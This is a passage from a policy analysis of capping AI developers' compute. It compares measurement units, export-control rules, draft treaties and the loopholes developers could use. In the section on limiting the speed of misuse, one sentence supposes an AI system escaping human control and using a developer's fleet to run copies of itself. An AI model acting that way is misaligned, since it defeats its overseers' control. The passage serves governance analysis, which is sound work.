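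One remedy is a score that combines several features. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) combines speed, memory size, memory speed, link speed and energy efficiency, each relative to the H100. The H20 scores 0.75, although its speed is 15% of an H100's. But somebody has to choose the weights, and training and inference need different ones. A second limit, on memory, would be easier to defend. Scher and colleagues use one in their treaty, though they consider speed more important. The US export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also sets separate limits for processing performance and memory speed.

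Links between chips matter most for large training runs, in which thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results. Ten thousand chips in one well-connected cluster can train a model that would take unreasonably long to train if the same chips were scattered across small offices. Both arrangements have the same total FLOP/s. The draft treaty therefore also defines a cluster as chips that share a site, work together over a network, or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second between their servers.

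All these speeds are theoretical peaks. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an engineer's analysis of Nvidia's new Rubin system, expects it to be 1.5 to 2 times faster than the previous system on most workloads. Nvidia claims it is 3.5 times faster for training with 4-bit numbers and Nvidia's own software. A cap based on peak speed is easier to enforce because peak speed depends only on the hardware, but it can overstate how much a new chip adds.

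### Total processing performance and H100-equivalents

Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of chip capacity. It allows for precision by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do per second without sparsity. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. An H100 does about 494.5 trillion steps per second at 16 bits, or 989 trillion operations, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, which gives almost the same result, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The chip's TPP is the highest result across bit lengths, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain.

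Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 16 × 15,824 = 253,184, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in one cluster outside a monitored facility. Their combined 16-bit speed is 15,824 trillion FLOP/s, which matches the TPP of a single chip only because the speed is 989 × 16 chips and the TPP is 989 × 16 bits.

The treaty defines an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits or a TPP of 15,824. The two definitions agree for an H100 but not for a Rubin. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists Rubin's training speeds as 4,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits. If these exclude sparsity, the 8-bit and 4-bit speeds both give a TPP of 140,000. A Rubin is then 4.0 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed but 8.8 by TPP. The treaty limits an unmonitored cluster to 16 H100-equivalents, which would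 allow three Rubins by the first definition but only one by the second.

TPP overstates a Rubin chip's advantage if the developer still needs 16-bit numbers, while 16-bit speed understates it if 8 or 4 bits are enough. TPP is the safer choice for a cap meant to slow research, because developers have a strong incentive to make 8-bit or 4-bit numbers work.

Speed units also go out of date. For export control, the US government once used a formula that rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. Its agencies concluded that the formula had not kept up with computer design and that it rated cheap, widely available machines as equal to specialised ones, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). A compute cap that lasts for years would need a procedure for revising its formula.

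### A 100-megawatt site in every unit

To compare the units, suppose a developer fills a 100-megawatt site with H100s, and later replaces them all with Rubins.

*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) gives figures for an eight-chip H100 server that imply a draw of 10.2 kilowatts. With an assumed 25% added for cooling and power conversion, each chip needs about 1.6 kilowatts, so the site holds about 62,700 H100s. For the Rubin site, Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt "AI factory" list 40,000 chips, or 2.5 kilowatts of site power each. The yearly FLOP figures assume 40% utilisation.

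Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,250 each. The Rubin price of about $54,000 is an extrapolation from that figure. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that release prices doubled about every five years, and the Rubin was released four years after the H100.

| Unit | H100 site | Rubin site | Rubin site relative to H100 site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 62,700 | 40,000 | 0.64 |
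| FLOP/s, 16-bit | 6.2 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| FLOP/s, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^20 | 7.0 × 10^20 | 5.6 |
| H100-equivalents, by 16-bit speed | 62,700 | 162,000 | 2.6 |
| H100-equivalents, by TPP | 62,700 | 354,000 | 5.6 |
| TPP | 0.99 billion | 5.6 billion | 5.6 |
| Megawatts | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Accelerator-hours per year | 550 million | 350 million | 0.64 |
| FLOP per year, 16-bit | 7.8 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 2.6 |
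| FLOP per year, 8-bit | 1.6 × 10^27 | 8.8 × 10^27 | 5.6 |
| Cost of chips | $2.0 billion | $2.2 billion | 1.1 |

Nvidia may have assumed a different cooling overhead. If the H100 site's overhead were only 10%, the site would hold 71,300 chips, and every ratio except the one for megawatts would fall by about an eighth. Even then, a developer that replaced its H100s with Rubins could truthfully report a 36% cut in chips while its peak speed rose by a factor of 2.6 or more.

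A cap in megawatts would at least count the two sites as equal. Large power connections are hard to hide, and the unit applies to every make of chip. But a megawatt cap doesn't account for efficiency. Cutting the cooling overhead from 25% to 10% would make room for 14% more H100s on the same connection. A developer could also lower the power limit of each H100 and install more of them, running them all below full speed. The law would have to specify whether the cap applied to the size of the connection, the power drawn or the rated power of the chips.

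Money is a convenient unit because companies already keep accounts and auditors already check them. A cap on purchases would limit installed compute, and a cap on yearly spending for research computing would limit usage. But the amount of compute a given sum buys varies by company and over time. A company that designs its own chips may pay much less for each FLOP/s than one that buys from Nvidia. The cap would also tighten during a chip shortage and loosen when prices fall, without any decision by the government.

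### Accelerator-hours and FLOP

An accelerator-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Cloud companies already bill customers this way, so the records often exist. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour and a Rubin does about 5.8 × 10^18. A regulator could correct for this difference by converting everything to H100-hours, but a developer could still do more research in the same hours by raising utilisation. The regulator would also have to specify whether a chip that is reserved but idle counts.

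FLOP measure the computation itself. If a regulator estimated them from chip-hours by assuming 40% utilisation, but the developer achieved 50%, the estimate would miss a fifth of the computation.

Precision also complicates counting operations. The draft treaty counts either the operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If the conversion follows bit length, 10^24 operations at 32 bits count as 2 × 10^24, while 10^24 operations at 4 bits count as 10^24. TPP would weight each 4-bit operation at a quarter of a 16-bit one. The treaty's rule stops developers from shrinking their total by using shorter numbers. It also gives a developer with spare chips a reason to go back to longer numbers, which take more chip time but may achieve more per operation.

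A share limit has no unit of its own, but the government still has to choose what it is a share of. Suppose a developer's fleet has equal numbers of H100s and Rubins, and capabilities research is limited to 15%, as Larsen and Dean propose. If the limit is a share of chips, the developer can fill the whole 15% with Rubins, which gives research 24% of the fleet's 16-bit speed, or 27% of its TPP.

### Why equal FLOP need not mean equal research value

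Even a perfect count of FLOP can't measure how much a developer learned from them. Epoch AI, a research institute, argued this in a 2025 essay with writers from a Google DeepMind newsletter. Regulators usually add up the FLOP of pretraining and later training, as if each FLOP contributed equally to what the model can do. Epoch's main counterexample is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and related methods to teach a model to work through problems at length.

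OpenAI's o1, in its high-effort setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch estimated that o1's reasoning training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount of compute for extra pretraining would have made almost no difference.

The comparison is suggestive but rests on guesses, because OpenAI had not published the compute figures or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Some of the gain also comes from o1 spending longer on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides clearer evidence. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

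The advantage of reasoning training probably shrinks as developers do more of it. Reasoning training only works well on a strong pretrained model, and a developer that gets more from it than from pretraining will keep shifting compute towards it until the returns are similar. Developers were already making this shift when Epoch wrote, with compute for reasoning training growing about tenfold every three to five months. The old ratio may no longer hold, but a new method could create a similar advantage at any time, and a cap in FLOP would not account for it.

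The usual total also leaves out some useful computation. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, and the teacher's compute would not be counted under most rules. Developers also use models to write training data and to train the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. Writing the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

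The size of each experiment also matters. A developer could spend 10^26 FLOP on one big training run or on 100,000 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each. Researchers developed half of Barnett's 36 innovations with no more than 10^21 FLOP each. The big run produces a model the company can sell and shows whether its methods work at full scale, while the small experiments test many more ideas. A regulator might try to weight each activity by its research value, but Epoch warns that nobody understands well how much each one contributes. Developers would also relabel their work to get the lowest weight.

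### Counting every activity, failed runs included

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends counting only pretraining compute. Heim and Koessler point out that the known relationship between compute and performance is based on pretraining, that later training usually added only about 1% more compute, and that developers fine-tune the same model many times, so someone would have to keep recalculating its total. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

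Reasoning training has since undermined the argument from size. More importantly, Heim and Koessler were discussing thresholds for choosing which models to scrutinize more closely. A compute cap is meant to limit a developer's research, so the total across all its activities matters more than the amount used for any one model.

Suppose a cap allowed 10^25 FLOP for each released model. A developer could train ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, release the best one and discard the rest. It would have used nine times the limit in total and learned from every run, since even failed experiments show researchers what not to try next.

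A company-wide total is also simpler in some ways. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) points out that FLOP are hard to assign when a product combines several models, since adding up all their training compute may exaggerate the risk and counting each model separately may understate it. If the cap covers everything the company computes for research, each operation counts once, when it happens, whichever model it belongs to. Epoch suggests regulating organisations instead of models partly for this reason.

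Counting all the compute a developer uses would discourage it from repeating experiments to check them, and a run that crashed because of faulty hardware would use up part of the allowance. Safety tests would compete with other research unless they had their own allowance. The total would also leave out compute that someone else had paid for, because a developer could start from a rival's open model or train its own model on the answers of a rival's model. These are reasons to set the limit carefully, but leaving out failed runs would create a much bigger loophole.

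For a cap on installed compute, TPP with a separate memory limit leaves the fewest gaps. For a usage cap, the best unit is FLOP across all research, with a fixed rule for numerical precision.

| Unit | What it measures | Cap it suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Physical devices | Installed, for a short freeze or a fleet of one model | Speed, memory and links |
| FLOP/s | Peak computing speed at a stated precision | Installed | Memory, links and work at other precisions |
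| H100-equivalents | Peak speed relative to one H100 | Installed | The same as FLOP/s or TPP, depending on the definition |
| TPP | Peak speed multiplied by bit length | Installed, with a memory limit | Memory, links and whether short numbers are usable |
| Megawatts | Electrical power | Installed, as a backstop or cross-check | Efficiency of chips and cooling |
| Accelerator-hours | Chips multiplied by time in use | Usage, where only billing or scheduling records exist | Chip speed and utilisation |
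| FLOP | Operations performed | Usage | Precision, unless the rule fixes it, and research value |
| Money | Spending on chips or computing services | Either, as a cross-check | Price changes and in-house chips bought at cost |

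## Capping the chips, clusters or power a developer holds

A government that has chosen a unit for an installed-compute cap still has to decide which chips count, whether the limit applies to a company, a site or a country, and what happens to chips above the limit. US officials have dealt with similar problems in reporting and export rules. They didn't write those rules to slow American developers' research, but the wording shows how a cap might count chips and where a developer could find gaps.

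### Whose chips count

A developer can own chips directly, hold them through a subsidiary, lease them for years or rent them by the hour from a cloud company. Suppose the example developer has a million H100-equivalents. It owns 400,000, rents 500,000 and holds 100,000 through a subsidiary. A cap on what the developer itself owns would miss 60% of its compute.

Adding up the chips a corporate group owns is fairly easy. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control where advanced chips could go, let approved companies build data centres around the world. Each could place no more than 25% of its total TPP outside the United States and a list of allies, according to the regulation published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. That total included chips owned by its parents and subsidiaries, according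 to the copy on CustomsMobile. By this count, the example developer holds 500,000 H100-equivalents.

A cap is harder to apply to partly owned ventures. In September 2025 the bureau extended some export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a company on its restricted lists, then suspended the extension for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025). If a compute cap used the same threshold, a developer could avoid it by putting chips in a venture in which it held 49%. A test based on who decides what the chips run would be harder to avoid, but a regulator would have to read contracts as well as share registers.

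Neither approach to ownership covers rented chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the bureau used to advise that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Ryan Fedasiuk, a think-tank researcher, told the Hindustan Times that Chinese laboratories had rented advanced chips abroad for years. He also said that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. An American developer under an ownership cap could sell its chips to a cloud company and rent them back.

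In November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The department's summary gives no number, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) both put the threshold at more than 12 million TPP. That is about 86 Rubins, or about 750 H100s according to a TechCrunch estimate relayed in UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*.

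A supplier needs a licence to exceed the threshold, and officials decide each application on its merits, so the threshold is not a fixed limit. The rule counts the compute that a company can use, including through an intermediary, whoever owns the chips. According to Katten, it also covers customers that train or provide models for a restricted company. A domestic cap written this way would count all of the example developer's million H100-equivalents, plus a contractor's chips if the contractor trained models for the developer.

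Counting the chips a developer has access to creates a problem, because a rented chip has both an owner and a user. If it counts only toward the user's limit, a cloud company that also develops AI could rent out half its chips, stay under its own limit and take the chips back when the leases ended. If it counts toward both limits, cloud companies would stop renting out chips. One compromise would be to count a rented chip toward the user's limit, and also toward the owner's if the owner develops frontier AI and can end the lease at short notice.

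The limit would also have to apply at every moment. A developer that rented 500,000 extra chips for one month would add fewer than 42,000 to its yearly average, but its research could run much faster during that month.

### Cluster, site, company or country

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about any cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, the speed of about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The order did not limit how many such clusters a company could build. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

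The example developer's fleet is almost ten times as fast as the threshold. If the developer spread its chips evenly over ten sites, each site would run at 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s, below the threshold, and the developer would have nothing to report. Splitting the chips this way hardly matters for a reporting rule meant to find giant training clusters, but it would defeat a cap on research. Small experiments and AI researchers don't need to be in the same building, so ten clusters of 100,000 chips could do most of the research that one cluster of a million could.

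The November 2026 rule goes further by adding together "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. But as the law firms describe it, a restricted company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres without any one data centre exceeding 12 million TPP.

The AI Diffusion Rule set limits for whole countries. It gave close allies unlimited access to AI chips and arms-embargoed countries almost none. Every other country was allocated 790 million TPP by default, or about 50,000 H100s, and could get up to twice that by making security commitments to the US government, as Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared the system to the Allies' rationing in the First World War and warned that importers without special approval would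 race each other for their country's quota. Such a quota doesn't limit any particular developer, because one developer could take nearly all of it.

National totals would still be useful in a treaty, since governments can hold one another responsible for them. But a government bound only by a national total might let one laboratory grow while the others shrank.

Under the same rule, small orders needed no licence as long as each recipient got no more than 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security added up shipments from every exporter, including those that passed through middlemen, so a buyer couldn't get around the limit by splitting its order. But the limit reset each year, and a buyer that reached it five years in a row would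 hold about 8,500 H100s, so a cap on holdings would need a running total across years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody can say how well these limits would have worked. It formally rescinded the rule in the same document that introduced the November 2026 rule. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave national security and foreign policy as the reasons for the old rule. The new rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing export restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

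To slow a developer's research, a government would have to set one limit for the whole company, covering all its sites, affiliates and rented chips. The export rules contain most of the necessary definitions but don't provide the legal authority. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and a cap on American companies at home would be an even bigger step.

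### Approving purchases and dealing with the excess

Under a company-wide cap, a developer that wants to buy chips could declare the TPP it already controls. The regulator would subtract this from the cap and allow suppliers to deliver only up to the remainder.

Some of the paperwork needed for a cap already exists. The November 2026 rule makes suppliers check who owns and controls a data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to say, Katten explains, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. American companies in those countries are exempt if they file monthly reports listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the products, the quantities and the total processing performance (TPP). A regulator could use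 reports like these to keep a running total of a developer's chips.

A foreign data centre also needs a new authorisation if it later starts to provide the restricted access, even for chips it has already installed. A domestic cap would need a similar rule for a data centre that switched from serving a bank to serving a capped developer.

Companies that design their own chips don't buy them from Nvidia, so a regulator would have to check the factories that make them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes such a control in the November rule, which requires chip factories and packaging companies to get a licence before transferring certain advanced chips whose designer lacks approved or authorised status. As Heim and colleagues observed, a few firms control chip manufacturing and packaging, so a regulator would have few places to check.

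If the government sets the cap at a developer's present holdings, the developer has no excess to deal with. Scher and colleagues cite the SALT I agreement of 1972, which froze the number of American and Soviet ballistic missile launchers, as an arms-control precedent for a freeze. They also cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

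Scrapping chips would be expensive. A cap that halved the example developer's fleet would leave 500,000 surplus H100s, worth about $15.6 billion at 2025 prices for new chips. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and Scher and colleagues suggest that a government could use its power to take property to bring chips into monitored sites. Used chips would be worth less than new ones, but compensation for one company could still reach billions of dollars.

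The developer could instead sell the surplus to a cloud company that does no AI research of its own. The chips would keep serving customers, and the developer would lose control of them, provided the cap also counted chips it rented. Switching the surplus chips off would be quicker and cheaper, but easy to reverse.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025 has the strictest chip rule of any detailed proposal, but it does not limit how many chips a company or country may hold. It limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, so three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. Larger clusters must be in facilities that the country has declared and that other parties can monitor.

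Each country would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. It would update the register at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and a technical body set up by the treaty would have to approve each move. Countries could not split up clusters or rotate chips between sites to stay under the limit. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction.

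Scher and colleagues chose 16 because individuals rarely own that much computing power, and because illegal training on so few chips would be very slow. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to do 10^22 FLOP and five years to do 10^24. (Scher and colleagues put the first figure at about a week, which requires the chips to run at nearly full speed.)

Those two amounts are also the treaty's main limits on training:

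| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approved methods only, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

The example developer could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better algorithms will make models trained at the limit more capable. They call their numbers best guesses. The technical body's director could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless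 the United States and China, the treaty's first two governing members, agreed to keep it.

The example developer could therefore keep all its chips, in monitored buildings, and continue serving customers with existing models, but it would no longer be allowed to train new frontier models. The thresholds apply to single runs, however, and the half of its fleet now used for research could do about 620,000 runs of 10^22 FLOP each in a year. The draft deals with this by separately banning research that advances frontier AI.

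Scher and colleagues' proposal combines a rule about where chips may be with strict limits on their use. The limits depend on the location rule, because inspectors can't check what a chip is doing until they know where it is. They concede that no government currently has the political will for the proposal, and their appendices describe a staged version.

### Limiting power

A government could also limit a developer's electricity. The example developer's million H100s would need about 1.6 gigawatts, based on the server power and cooling figures in the earlier comparison of units. A company-wide power cap would have to include electricity the developer generates itself and its share of the power used at rented sites, where the meter usually measures the whole building.

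Existing controls on power apply to places rather than to developers. For example, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. A pause can stop a site from growing without anyone counting chips. But it doesn't take power away from data centres already running, and a developer can build in another state or rent space from a company that got its connection earlier. It also affects data centres that have nothing to do with AI research.

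A grid pause is a poor substitute for a cap on a developer, but it could support one, because an application for another 500 megawatts would be hard to reconcile with a company's claim that it has stopped expanding.

### Moving a frozen fleet to research

The main weakness of all these versions is that a developer can move more of a frozen fleet to research. If the example developer raised research's share of its compute from 50% to 80%, it would have 60% more research compute without adding a chip. With the exponent of 0.7 used earlier, research would go about 39% faster, and a year's progress would take between eight and nine months. Research would still be slower than if the fleet had doubled, but not slower than it is today.

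A government could anticipate this and set a lower cap. To keep research compute from rising above a chosen level, it would calculate

allowed fleet = present fleet × (target research compute ÷ present research compute) × (present research share ÷ highest likely research share)

If research would likely take at most 80% of the fleet, the cap must shrink the fleet by 37.5% just to hold research compute at its present level. Halving research compute requires shrinking the fleet by 69%, to 312,500 H100-equivalents. The developer would then use 250,000 for research and 62,500 for customers, who would lose 87.5% of the 500,000 they had before.

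The highest likely share is hard to guess, and it depends on how much the developer minds losing its customers.

### When lost revenue would deter the shift

To go from 50% to 80%, the developer would have to take 300,000 H100-equivalents away from customers. Assuming customers pay $3 an hour for each one, the developer would give up about $7.9 billion a year in revenue.

Without a cap, a developer would probably never move chips away from serving customers. It could buy 300,000 more H100s for about $9.4 billion at 2025 prices and use them for several years. Even with buildings and power included, that should cost much less than turning customers away. A cap rules out this cheaper option, so a developer will be more tempted to move chips than its past behaviour suggests.

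The price would not stay at $3 either if a cap covered the whole industry and every developer moved chips to research, because customers would bid against one another for the compute still for sale. How far the price rises depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If ε is constant, revenue is proportional to Q^(1 − 1/ε), where Q is the compute sold. The table shows what happens when Q falls by 60%.

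| Elasticity of demand | Change in revenue |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | −37% |
| 5 | −52% |

If only one developer shifts its chips, it faces a high elasticity of demand, because its customers can go to a rival. If all developers shift theirs together, customers don't have that option and the elasticity is lower. Lost revenue is therefore a stronger deterrent to a developer acting alone. A cap on the whole industry slows the field more than a cap on one developer, but it weakens this deterrent.

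Revenue would matter most to a developer that had large debts, might lose its customers for good, or expected little from faster research. It would matter less to one with large reserves or government funding. A developer hoping to pull far ahead through automated research might accept two years of lost revenue, about $16 billion, and investors who shared that hope might cover the loss. That hope will become more plausible as AI systems take over more research, so the need for revenue is likely to restrain developers least when a government most wants to slow them.

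A developer might be able to move compute to research without losing customers or revenue. If it used half its fleet to serve customers and learned to serve them with 40% of that compute, it could meet the same demand with 20% of its fleet and move the other 30% to research.

AI Futures Project's idea of reserving a minimum share of compute for customers would prevent the shift directly. But a regulator would then have to know what the chips were being used for, as it would under a usage cap.

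### Limiting the speed of misuse

A developer can break a usage cap by changing what its chips run, perhaps in an afternoon. Breaking an installed-compute cap takes longer because the developer has to get more chips, and the suppliers, builders and power companies involved may notice.

The size of the fleet also limits how fast someone could misuse it. If a forbidden research project needed 10^28 FLOP, the example developer could finish it in a little under ten months by using every chip it has. A developer that had doubled its fleet under a usage cap would need less than five months, and one whose fleet a government had halved would need about 19 months. The same limit would apply to a thief or a government that seized the fleet, or to an AI system that escaped human control and used the fleet to run copies of itself.

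Sceptics could reply that even the halved fleet could carry out a training run of 10^26 FLOP in six days, so a moderate cap gives very little protection against a project of that size. Scher and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own draft treaty, which leaves existing chips in place. If countries instead dismantled their chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder option to keep the benefits of today's AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. They also expect chips in a few known places to be easier to disable. Their choice seems reasonable as long as other countries would act within weeks, but a smaller fleet is much safer if they would take months to agree.

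### Doing without a definition of research

To enforce a cap on installed compute, a regulator has to find the chips and work out who controls them. It doesn't have to decide whether an experiment counts as capabilities or safety research, or whether an AI system that writes code for engineers is doing research at all. A developer therefore can't avoid the cap by renaming a project, though inspecting sites and keeping chip registers are still hard.

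In practice, though, governments find it hard to ignore what chips are used for. The November 2026 rule exempts computing access used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, if a company files the required notice with the government. The draft treaty lets the technical body make exceptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Such exemptions make a cap harder to enforce, because someone must again check what the chips are running, but a cap without them would be harder to pass.

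### The cost to ordinary services

Every cap on installed compute restricts customers as well as research, an objection also made to data-centre moratoria. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records poses no threat of an intelligence explosion, but if the developer can't add chips, the hospital competes for them with the developer's own researchers. Customer demand would probably keep growing, so customers would face higher prices or long waits even if the developer never moved chips from serving them to research.

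Advocates could answer that the cap need only cover frontier developers. Cloud companies that do no frontier research could hold any number of chips and run the developers' finished models for customers. The developers would earn licence fees, and customers would hardly notice the cap. This would work only if developers had no say over what those chips run and the regulator could tell when a cloud company starts doing research for a developer. Developers would also have to send their models' parameters to outside companies, which would give thieves more places to steal them from.

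Scher and colleagues would leave chips where people can use them and restrict training instead. This avoids much of the harm to customers, but it depends on inspectors who can tell inference from training, and it gives up the protection that a small fleet provides. A government that wants that protection without depriving ordinary services of chips could freeze developers' own fleets and let independent cloud companies grow, provided it counts every chip a developer rents.

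## Capping the compute a developer spends on research

A government that preferred a usage cap could limit the size of any single training run. It could instead set a research budget, which limits the total FLOP a developer can use for research in a given period, or a share limit, which limits research to a percentage of the developer's compute.

The example developer, which has a million H100-equivalents and splits them evenly between research and customers, resembles Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and OpenAI about 1.7 million, and that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference that year. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts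 research at about 60% of the total.

### A limit on one training run

A limit on the compute used in a single run is the easiest usage cap to write. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains that regulators like to measure training compute because it is a number, a developer can estimate it before a run starts, and others can verify it afterwards. Large runs cost millions of dollars, so a high limit doesn't affect universities, small companies or individual researchers.

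Most research happens outside the big training runs. Final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) adds two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The estimates are rough, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. The rest went on things like experiments at various scales, generating training data, and training models that the companies never released.

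These are shares of spending, and final runs' share of FLOP may be higher. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs reached 40% utilisation and other research only 20%, final runs that took a tenth of the chip time would account for 18% of the computation. A limit on single runs would still leave the other 82% uncapped, and the developer could also use any compute it saved on the final run for more experiments.

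A better model does not always require a larger training run. OpenAI had used around 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT, but it trained GPT-5 with less than it used for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

Limiting the size of training runs can still slow the search for new methods, because some methods work only on large models. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* gives the example of reasoning training, which wouldn't have worked well on a model the size of GPT-2, however much compute researchers had used to look for it. A low enough limit might keep developers from finding the next such method, but nobody knows in advance how low the limit would have to be.

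### Thresholds of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a worldwide ban on AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop. Developers of systems that take between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to follow rules on matters such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. The treaty would also ban human-level AI regardless of the compute used, and signatories would review the upper threshold at least once a year.

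The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's later draft has the same ceiling for new training runs, but it lets developers keep serving customers with existing models. Miotti's treaty prohibits possession and use as well as development, so countries would have to switch off every model above the ceiling, including DeepSeek-V3. The treaty's definition of FLOP would also need to change, because it counts only 32-bit operations. Developers mostly train with numbers shorter than 32 bits, so read literally, the definition would exclude most of their training.

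Neither threshold limits the number of runs, and the example developer would have enough research compute for about 6,200 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year. Even the lighter rules would not cover experiments below 10^21 FLOP, which is enough compute for half of the innovations Barnett studied.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sets the training limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, which was more than any model had used when he wrote. He also limits how fast an AI system may run, to 10^20 FLOP/s. Both are starting values that governments could change. He wants to prevent superintelligence, and concedes that such limits are unlikely to stop human-level AI unless they are quite low.

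Aguirre counts far more than the final training run toward the training limit. A model's total includes every computation that could have changed the result: training, fine-tuning, preparing the data and, if another model wrote some of the data, training that model too. The count goes back to the point where a person significantly changed the material. If only the final training counted, as is usual, the example developer would stay under the limit, because its final training takes about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

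If the developer trains a model with 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP and has it write data for a successor of the same size, the first model's total counts toward the successor's. The successor's total is then more than 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which exceeds the limit.

Aguirre does not count trial models that a person decided to discard, so his limit leaves a loophole for failed runs that a company-wide total would close. The exemption would not seem to apply if an AI system chose which model to keep, and code that AI systems wrote without human changes wouldn't stop the count either. As AI systems took over a developer's research, more of its past computation would therefore count towards each new model, and the limit would tighten just when a government would want it to. Developers could respond by paying people to make small edits, and regulators would have to decide which edits were significant.

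The speed limit raises a similar question about what counts as one system. Aguirre describes an AI system as connected neural networks together with other software. At 40% utilisation, reaching the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s takes about a quarter of the example developer's fleet, so the developer could run all its chips as four separate systems and stay just inside the limit. But if automated researchers that read one another's results count as a single system, they would all have to run on that quarter of the fleet.

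### A yearly budget with a tax below it

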